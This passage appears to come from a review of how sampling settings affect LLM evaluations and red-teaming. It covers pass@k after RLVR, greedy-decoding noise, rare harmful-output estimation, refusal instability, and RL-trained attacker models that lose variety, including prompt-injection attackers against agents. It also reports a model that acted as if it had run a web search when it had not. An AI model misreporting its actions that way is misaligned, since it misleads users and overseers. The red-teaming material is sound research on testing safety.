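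Not all models are so consistent, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about typical evaluations. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancels much of the variance between questions because models of similar ability tend to fail on the same ones. Most of the remaining variance came from differences among a model's answers to the same question, so averaging more samples helped considerably. If the evaluator takes one sample per problem and ignores the pairing, a model scoring around 50 percent on HumanEval's 164 programming problems must lead another by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With pairing and averaging, a lead of 2 to 4 points is enough.

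The temperature affects whether an evaluation's variance comes mostly from differences between questions or from differences between samples for the same question. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, Wang found that variance between questions dominated at T = 0.2 and variance within questions dominated at T = 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A sensible evaluator would first draw a few samples per question, estimate both variances, and then decide whether to add more samples or more questions.

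Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. Suppose a model's probability p of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At T = 1, a single sample per question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions and 1/6 within them. Greedy decoding turns every p above 1/2 into 1 and every other p into 0. The variance is still 1/4, but it is now all between questions, so drawing more samples per question can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the mean score. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, mean accuracy is 67 percent at T = 1 and 75 percent with greedy decoding.

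### Crossing curves after RLVR

The best-known real example of a ranking that reverses with k comes from RLVR rather than preference fine-tuning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

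The RLVR models were ahead with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

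A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they checked only about six problems per model and found valid reasoning for most of them. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program must pass all its tests.

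The crossing is less general than the paper's summary suggests. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on the 500 problems in MATH500. All scores are percentages.

| RLVR training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
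| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the two models were practically tied at k = 256, and the trained one was ahead by five problems on MATH500. Three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model on Omni-MATH. Each Omni-MATH score at k = 256 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these early differences mean little. The fall from 69.1 to 63.9 after longer training is more convincing. Over those 450 steps, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising while the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

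Some of the large gain at k = 1 probably comes from formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and they note that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them. A few examples might have raised the base models' pass@1 considerably, which would make the curves cross at a smaller k.

Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@128. In Kirk and colleagues' study, summaries also became less varied with a stronger penalty.

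### Choosing a temperature for two models

The same temperature doesn't give two models the same amount of randomness. When Yue and colleagues varied the temperature, the base model's accuracy dropped above T = 1, while the RLVR model's remained fairly stable. They chose 0.6 because both models did well there. But the RLVR model's answers had much lower entropy at that setting, so the base model may have scored higher at high k only because its samples were more random.

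To test this, they raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at T = 0.6. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The RLVR model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the gap. This is right for the entropy they matched, which is the average randomness per token, but it doesn't rule out a broader loss of variety. Two models can have the same entropy per token even if one varies its method and the other only its wording. The control does show that raising the temperature doesn't undo the narrowing here, just as it doesn't in preference-tuned models.

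Which temperature is fair depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To compare the models' own distributions, an evaluator should use T = 1 without top-p, because other settings generally alter the distributions by different amounts. To compare what users will experience, the evaluator should use the product's settings. To find out how many problems each model can solve in k attempts, the evaluator should choose the best temperature for each model at that k, trying the same number of settings for both and using separate questions to make the choice. Yue and colleagues didn't do this for their main curves. Since higher temperatures tend to suit larger k, their setting may have underestimated both models at k = 256, and we can't tell which one it underestimated more.

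### Does RLVR add abilities?

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. In a test on just two AIME problems with 16 answers each, the base model assigned the RLVR model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical ones. They contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every k.

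In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with RLVR on mathematics problems and drew 256 answers per question before and after training to see which questions the models improved on. The smaller model gained an average of 36.6 points on training questions that it had solved 65 to 128 times before RLVR, but only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times.

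They again attribute this to the model learning only from the answers it samples. If a model answers a question correctly 2 times in 256, eight samples will all be wrong 94 percent of the time, and the question then has no effect on training. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions can make the correct answers even rarer.

The data show a lack of progress on hard questions more clearly than they show harm. Of the test questions that the base model had solved one to four times, 16.7 percent went unsolved after training. But even if training changed nothing, a question with a success rate of 2 in 256 would go unsolved in a fresh set of 256 answers 13 percent of the time. A model that fails a problem 256 times has, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate below about 1.2 percent, which doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem.

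Kim and colleagues also found evidence against the view that RLVR merely selects. Fine-tuning the smaller base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6 to 63.4 percent. Fine-tuning it on the RLVR model's correct answers raised it to 74.2, almost the RLVR model's own 74.8. The two sets of answers must differ in some way that matters for learning, though the RLVR model's weren't noticeably longer and didn't contain more words that signal reflection, such as "wait". The researchers infer that RLVR produced good answers that the base model's distribution had lacked. The results are equally consistent with the weaker claim that the base model could already write such answers but did so too rarely for them to make up much of its own training set.

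The disagreement is partly about how rare a correct answer must be before it counts as beyond the base model's ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that presents both sides, describes a formal argument that these algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so "never" has to mean "less often than some threshold". Kim and colleagues set theirs at roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If training raised a success rate from one in a million to one in two, it would formally count as selection, even though for practical purposes the model would have gained a new ability. Training could do this in stages, with each round making slightly better answers common enough for the next round to reinforce.

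These experiments therefore cover fairly short training runs on models of modest size, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model. The closest evidence for preference fine-tuning comes from Slocum and colleagues, who found that a model trained with ordinary DPO solved fewer hard mathematics problems in 128 attempts than one trained with a version that preserved more variety.

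### Greedy and sampled scores

Many published scores come from greedy decoding, while users usually receive sampled answers. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares tuned models' greedy scores with their average scores over 16 to 128 runs at T = 1 without top-p. Each cell gives the greedy score first and the sampled score second. AlpacaEval 2 is a set of open-ended requests, scored by how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's.

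| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5, 83.8 | 89.6, 84.1 | 49.6, 50.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 83.5, 72.0 | 67.7, 48.2 | 18.2, 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.6, 64.4 | 58.5, 31.8 | 26.8, 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 45.9, 42.0 | 37.8, 25.9 | 15.4, 13.0 |

Greedy decoding usually did better on mathematics and code, sometimes by a wide margin. Llama's score on HumanEval was almost twice as high with greedy decoding as with sampling, so a preference-trained model can still be very sensitive to the decoding method. On AlpacaEval, sampling was slightly better for most models. The decoding method can also change rankings. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

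Song and colleagues also tested six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained further, each with DPO or one of five related methods. On four of six benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, their scores generally varied less from run to run than the original model's. Preference training would have this effect if it pushes p towards 0 or 1. The original model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison isolates the effect of further preference training.

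But independent sampling can't explain all of the run-to-run variation in this study. With 1,319 GSM8K problems and an average accuracy of 64.4 percent, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points between runs, and the reported figure for Llama is 2.5. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the drop in variation after preference training may not be due only to a loss of variety in the model's outputs.

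### Why greedy decoding isn't exactly repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but Ansari's two computers sometimes produced different answers under it because of rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many requests they process together. When the change reverses the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, the rest of the answer may differ too.

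Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four tuned models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware configurations. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across configurations, or nearly three of the test's 30 problems. For the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. In 32-bit precision, accuracy on this test was practically the same on every configuration.

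Small differences between configurations affect reasoning models most, because their long answers give a difference more chances to matter and their top two tokens often have similar probabilities. In one example, a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one configuration, but 46.64 percent and 46.65 percent on another.

Commercial services have the same problem. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at T = 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical once the program's calculations no longer depended on how many requests it processed together.

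Accuracy from a single greedy run is therefore noisy, and readers can't tell how noisy from the score alone. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars, or using 32-bit precision for a single greedy run.

### Surveys of models and simulated people

Temperature matters less when a model has only two options and strongly prefers one. Didenko and colleagues used scenarios to measure whether a model leans towards sacred or secular values and towards obedience or personal freedom. They ran eleven of the models in their study both at T = 0 and at the temperature each vendor recommends, and found no statistically significant difference for any model on either scale. The models' ranking barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. With about 112 scenarios per scale, the test could have missed small shifts, and it didn't cover temperatures above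 the vendors' recommendations.

The role the prompt gave the model mattered far more. Averaged over all twenty models, the share of secular and pro-freedom choices was 57 percent when the model acted as someone's agent and 80 percent when it judged another person's behaviour.

Researchers also use language models to stand in for human respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and treat repeated answers as a sample of the population. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports conflicting results on accuracy. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found that when models were given people's backgrounds, their answers correlated with those of the matching groups. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found large mismatches with the opinions of American demographic groups, even when the prompt steered the model towards a group.

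Repeated sampling measures the model's distribution, which preference training may have moved away from the public's. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on a question and a tuned model gives the majority answer 98 percent of the time. A thousand samples would estimate the model's rate with a standard error of 0.4 points, but that rate is 43 points higher than the public's.

Raising the temperature is not a general remedy, because the right temperature varies by question and choosing it requires already knowing the survey result. If each answer is a single token and the program ignores all other tokens, a temperature of about 19 would lower a probability of 98 percent to 55 percent. On another question, where the model is just as certain but people split 80 to 20, the right temperature would be 2.8.

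Asking the model to state a whole distribution avoids some of this collapse but creates other problems. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* prompted nine open-weight models to estimate how likely travellers of different ages and education levels were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's favourite destinations settled after relatively few repetitions, but these favourites differed between models. Among Llama models of different sizes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, was between 0.36 and 0.50. Changing the traveller or the context in the prompt moved a single model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. The pattern held across temperatures and under greedy decoding. Models that differ this much can't all match the same population, so the stability of a model's answers isn't evidence that they are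 accurate.

### Settings to report

Readers can interpret a sampled evaluation, and compare it with others, if the evaluator reports:

- the exact model version, its known training stages, the prompt format with any worked examples, and the maximum answer length
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p, with the program that applied them, or a note that the vendor hides these settings
- how the evaluator chose the temperature for each model, and on which questions
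- the number of questions, the number of independent samples per question, and how many of those samples were correct for each question
- a standard error that treats the question, not the single answer, as the unit, and for two models the standard error of their difference on the same questions
- for greedy decoding, the number format, the hardware and the number of requests processed together

The count of correct samples per question is the most useful item to report and the one most often missing. Readers can use it to calculate mean accuracy, pass@k for every k up to the number of samples, and the variance within and between questions. To calculate a majority vote, they also need the wrong answers themselves.

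## Red-teaming coverage: rare outputs and repeated attacks

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model fail, usually before its developer releases it. Testers send requests to the model, and a person or another model judges the answers. Concentration can limit this search in both the tested model and the attacker. The tested model may refuse in nearly every sample, so testers never see a harmful answer that it can still produce. The attacker is often a language model too, and if it keeps writing the same attack, other weaknesses go untested.

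### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability p in each sample. The chance that n independent samples include at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for pass@k. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 1 percent with 100 samples and 63 percent with 10,000.

If all n samples are harmless, p is probably small but may not be zero. The largest p that would produce n harmless samples 5 percent of the time is about 3/n. After 10,000 harmless answers, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 0.03 percent. If users sent that request a million times, the model could still give up to about 300 harmful answers.

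Preference training tends to leave bad answers with small probabilities like these instead of removing them. Suppose a harmful answer and a refusal are equally likely before training, and the refusal's reward is 1 point higher. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the refusal by e^10, or about 22,000. The harmful answer then has a probability of about one in 22,000, and a test with 10,000 samples would miss it 64 percent of the time.

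### Harmful answers in 10,000 samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such answers appear. The study used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each of five tuned models answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1. A judge model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

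| Model | Requests answered harmfully, greedy | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 samples, it gave harmful answers to more requests.

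The last column counts a request the same whether it led to one harmful answer or 10,000, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm. Suppose five requests always produce a harmful answer and 227 others do so once in 10,000 samples. The five would account for over 99 percent of harmful answers. The other 227 matter mainly when someone can ask repeatedly until the model complies, or when very many people send the same request.

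Judge errors could inflate the last column. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request. But the judge used for all five models flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its error rate is similar across the models, errors can account for at most about 18 percentage points of any model's result, so most of Llama's 74 percent must be real.

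The experiment didn't include base models, so it can't show how much preference training reduced these probabilities. But it shows that a single greedy answer is weak evidence of what a tuned model can produce at T = 1.

### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n samples is

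(1/n) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i).

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Each time the altered model gives this answer, it counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a harmful answer. In 500 samples it will appear about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. The standard error is about 9 percent of that value. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take 1.25 million samples, and 500 samples from it would have a 95 percent chance of not including this answer.

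Real savings are much smaller because the ratio p/q differs between harmful answers. If the altered model rarely writes an answer that the original is fairly likely to write, that answer has a large weight, and the estimate jumps whenever it appears. Angell and colleagues therefore look for an alteration that makes harmful answers common while staying close to the original model. They report that this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

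On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with ordinary estimates from 10,000. This check excluded every request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, such as Phi-4's probability of five in a trillion for one request. The ordinary estimates are also uncertain when harm is rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05 and 0.18 percent.

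The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. It may also be less efficient than other methods. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* reports that a different estimator significantly outperforms importance sampling on red-team prompts.

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around safety training. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 paraphrases shows the range rather than the typical change, but differences of several orders of magnitude were common. A tester who samples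 one wording 10,000 times can therefore learn very little about how the model responds to other wordings of the same request.

### Refusals that change from sample to sample

Some inconsistency is common enough to appear in a few samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four tuned models 876 harmful requests and drew five answers to each at four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers didn't all receive the same label.

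| T | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Larsen attributes the changes at T = 0 to rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge. For Qwen2.5 7B, at least 9 of the 81 changes at T = 0 came from the judge alone. This noise presumably affects the results at other temperatures too, so the increase in changes with temperature is more informative than the number of changes at any one temperature.

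A changed label isn't always a safety failure, because the answer may only have shifted between a refusal and a cautious partial answer. In a closer look at Llama, Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers across all temperatures agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability therefore concerns requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse.

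Larsen recommends one sample per request for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. For Llama, a single answer matched the result of repeated sampling 98.7 percent of the time at T = 0 and 90.3 percent at T = 1. The advice is sound if the deployed model also uses greedy decoding. However, the high agreement at T = 0 shows only that greedy answers are repeatable, not what users receive at T = 1.

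Five samples are also unlikely to detect the rare failures that Angell and colleagues studied. If the model complies once in 10,000 samples, about one in 2,000 five-sample tests will include a harmful answer.

### Why test settings should match deployment

Testing with top-p can hide some outputs completely. Suppose that after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal have 99.9 percent of the probability, and one token that leads to a harmful answer has the remaining 0.1 percent. Top-p at 0.95 removes that token, so sampling never produces the harmful answer, however many samples the testers draw. If users sample the same model at T = 1 without top-p, about one answer in 1,000 will be harmful. The 3/n bound from the test is valid only for the model with top-p applied.

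The importance sampling correction p/q works only if the sampling distribution gives a positive probability to every harmful answer that the deployed model can produce. Top-p gives many of these answers a probability of zero, so they never appear in the sample and reweighting can't account for them. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model.

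Preference tuning makes truncation in tests more misleading because it often puts more than 95 percent of the probability on a single token, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes every other token. If the product uses the same top-p as the test, the test is accurate, and truncation does block the harmful answer in this example. But the developer of an open-weight model can't know which settings people will use, so a truncated test can't support a general claim about that model.

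Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. In the example, T = 2 raises the probability of the harmful token from 0.1 to 3.1 percent, so a tester needs about a thirtieth as many samples to find the failure. The failure rate at T = 2 doesn't show how often the failure occurs in deployment. Dividing it by 31 would correct for the temperature in this example, but the factor differs in other cases. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to 0.1 percent at T = 2, an increase by a factor of 1,000.

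A tester who can read the token probabilities could in principle correct for the temperature with importance sampling, but this rarely works well for long answers. Suppose that at T = 1 each step offers one token with a probability of 90 percent and another with 10 percent. At T = 2 the split becomes 75 to 25. A 200-token answer typically contains about 20 of the less likely tokens at T = 1 and about 50 at T = 2. Fewer than one in ten million answers drawn at T = 2 contain 20 or fewer of these tokens, so a test at that temperature would almost never draw the kind of answer that users usually get at T = 1.

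A higher temperature doesn't always make harmful answers more frequent. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was least common at T = 1 (3.0 percent). Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to engage with the request.

### From test samples to deployment

A deployed model receives far more requests than any test can include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of these requests from a small test set. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour in one sample. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, to predict how the highest probability will grow as the number of queries increases.

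Estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sample is a failure, provides more information than counting failures. A thousand queries sampled once each may produce no failures, even if some have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and others one in a billion. If researchers can estimate these probabilities, they can measure how quickly the risk rises among the worst queries and extrapolate the trend. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the test set and that users will send the same kinds of queries. A new way around the safety training would break the second assumption.

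The forecasts are only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities they use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* estimated some of these probabilities by sampling many answers. Angell and colleagues point out that the paper also used the probability of one fixed, hand-written output as a substitute that takes less compute. This can be far too low, because a model can usually express the same harmful content in many other ways. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own, more direct estimates as inputs to these forecasts.

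Angell and colleagues made a forecast of this kind from their own estimates. If F is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most some threshold, the chance that n new queries include at least one above the threshold is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1 percent of queries are above the threshold, the chance that 500 new queries include at least one of them is 99.3 percent. Predictions from 30 percent of the paraphrases matched the results for the other 70 percent well. But the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so both parts almost certainly contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the results for new requests would be harder.

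In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead start from recent real conversations with an older model. They remove the last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and use a grader to check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is their forecast of the rate in real traffic, which they check after the release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

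Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could predict. The simulation's accuracy across all kinds was 84 percent. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

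The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors remained when the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations, so changes in what users asked can't explain them. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one used in production, which they have since fixed. They don't say what differed, so it may not have been temperature or top-p. Still, the error shows that a test can be badly wrong, even with the right model and conversations, if it doesn't generate text the way the product does.

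The simulation also can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one case. They propose sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the imbalance, which would be importance sampling applied to inputs instead of outputs.

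Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that ordinary red-teaming has a related limitation. Because it searches for prompts that cause failures, it finds more of them than random testing does, but it doesn't estimate how often such prompts occur. Their method tracks the probability during the search by moving towards severe failures in stages. If one prompt in ten crosses a mild threshold, one in ten of those crosses a stricter one, and so on, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

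The method doesn't need access to a model's weights, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. They looked for wasteful behaviour, mainly extremely long answers, rather than harmful content. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict rates in deployment. The models generated all answers with greedy decoding, so the method misses rare answers that appear only with sampling.

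### When the attacker is a tuned model

Finding a request that triggers a failure is a separate problem from sampling enough answers to it. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the attacks, and developers often train it with reinforcement learning to write ones that succeed. An automatic judge usually supplies the reward, so this training resembles RLVR more than preference fine-tuning. However, the attacker typically starts from a tuned model, and the reinforcement learning makes its output even less varied.

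Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5. The table's middle column gives the average distance in meaning between attacks.

| Attacker | Variety of attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.24 | 1% |
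| Trained for success alone | 0.02 | 96% |
| With an added reward for novelty | 0.08 | 69% |
| With a separate goal for each attack | 0.11 | 89% |
| With a goal and a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% |

The attacker trained only for success almost always succeeded, but its attacks were nearly identical. The last method recovered much of the variety with a modestly lower success rate. It used greedy decoding, so the variety came from showing the attacker its earlier attempts rather than from random draws. Asking for several jokes in one message produces different jokes in much the same way.

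Its success rate in the table is inflated because the judge counted any unsafe answer as a success. When a stricter judge checked whether the answer met the goal assigned to the attack, the rate fell to 3 percent. The attacker had learned to produce unsafe answers, but mostly not the kind the researchers had asked for.

### How the narrowing develops

Two experiments from November 2026 tracked the narrowing step by step. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker against a smaller defender, rewarding the attacker only for successful attacks. After every second attacker update, Tava used DPO to train the defender to refuse attacks that had succeeded.

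Tava measured retained diversity, which is the average distance in meaning between attacks with the same aim, divided by its value before training. After 24 attacker updates, it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while the share of aims for which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent. Part of the diversity was lost because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, retained diversity was about 0.7.

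The follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the changing defender causes the narrowing. A defender that learns to refuse some attacks might leave the attacker with fewer that work. One run kept the defender fixed, and another updated it as before. A third updated the defender but halved the attacker's learning rate. The success rates in the table are shares of all attacks that worked against the original defender.

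| Run | Retained diversity, iteration 12 | Success | Retained diversity, iteration 24 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 61% | 0.519 | 67% |
| Updated defender | 0.891 | 50% | 0.552 | 84% |
| Updated defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 16% | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a fixed defender, so the narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. Updating the defender seems to have only delayed it, since the two runs had almost the same diversity by iteration 24. The lower learning rate also delayed it, partly because the attacker had learned less.

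Each of these conditions had only one run, and chance had a large effect early in training. The fixed and updated runs were set up identically until the first defender update, yet their retained diversity already differed by 0.16. The three earlier runs with an updated defender had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. So 0.891 is unusually high, and the typical gap from the fixed defender may be closer to 0.27 than to 0.40.

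Tava's records suggest how the reward narrows the attacks. From the first update on, successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in the full set were. New attacks that most resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so training that rewards only success keeps favouring the same kinds of attack. This explanation rests on correlations, since Tava didn't measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks or test a different reward.

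In the last few iterations of the fixed-defender run, 80 to 92 percent of attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with that opening worked 60 percent of the time, and attacks with other openings worked 47 percent of the time. The attacker had nearly stopped producing attacks that would have worked almost as often. This doesn't matter if the goal is one successful attack, but it is a serious loss for someone who wants a list of the defender's weaknesses.

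Suppose ten strategies work, and the attacker uses one of them 90 percent of the time and each of the others about 1.1 percent of the time. In 100 attacks, it will use about seven of the ten on average. If it uses its favourite 99.9 percent of the time instead, it will use only about one. Common measures of success can't detect this change. By iteration 24, all three attackers succeeded at least once in eight attempts for every aim, although the variety of their attacks differed considerably.

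The distance in meaning between attacks with the same aim fell by up to half during training. These attacks shared few three-word sequences beforehand, and this overlap barely changed, so counting different words wouldn't have revealed the narrowing either.

### Rewarding new strategies instead of new words

Rewarding the attacker for novelty as well as success is meant to reduce repeated attacks, but the attacker can often earn that reward without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text could easily raise measured diversity, so they penalized length. They also noticed that the attacks produced with the general novelty reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher diversity score.

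*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in AI agents, which can encounter malicious instructions in the documents and web pages they read. It compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both have some incentive for variety. PISmith's incentive favours less predictable tokens, while RL-Hammer's is based on comparing the wording or vectors of whole attacks. Neither checks whether an attack uses a different strategy, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its incentive by rewording the same attack.

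To measure strategies directly, He et al. had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then combined the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. A grader scored how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, this score should rise during training. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1 against one target model and 0.35 against another, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages.

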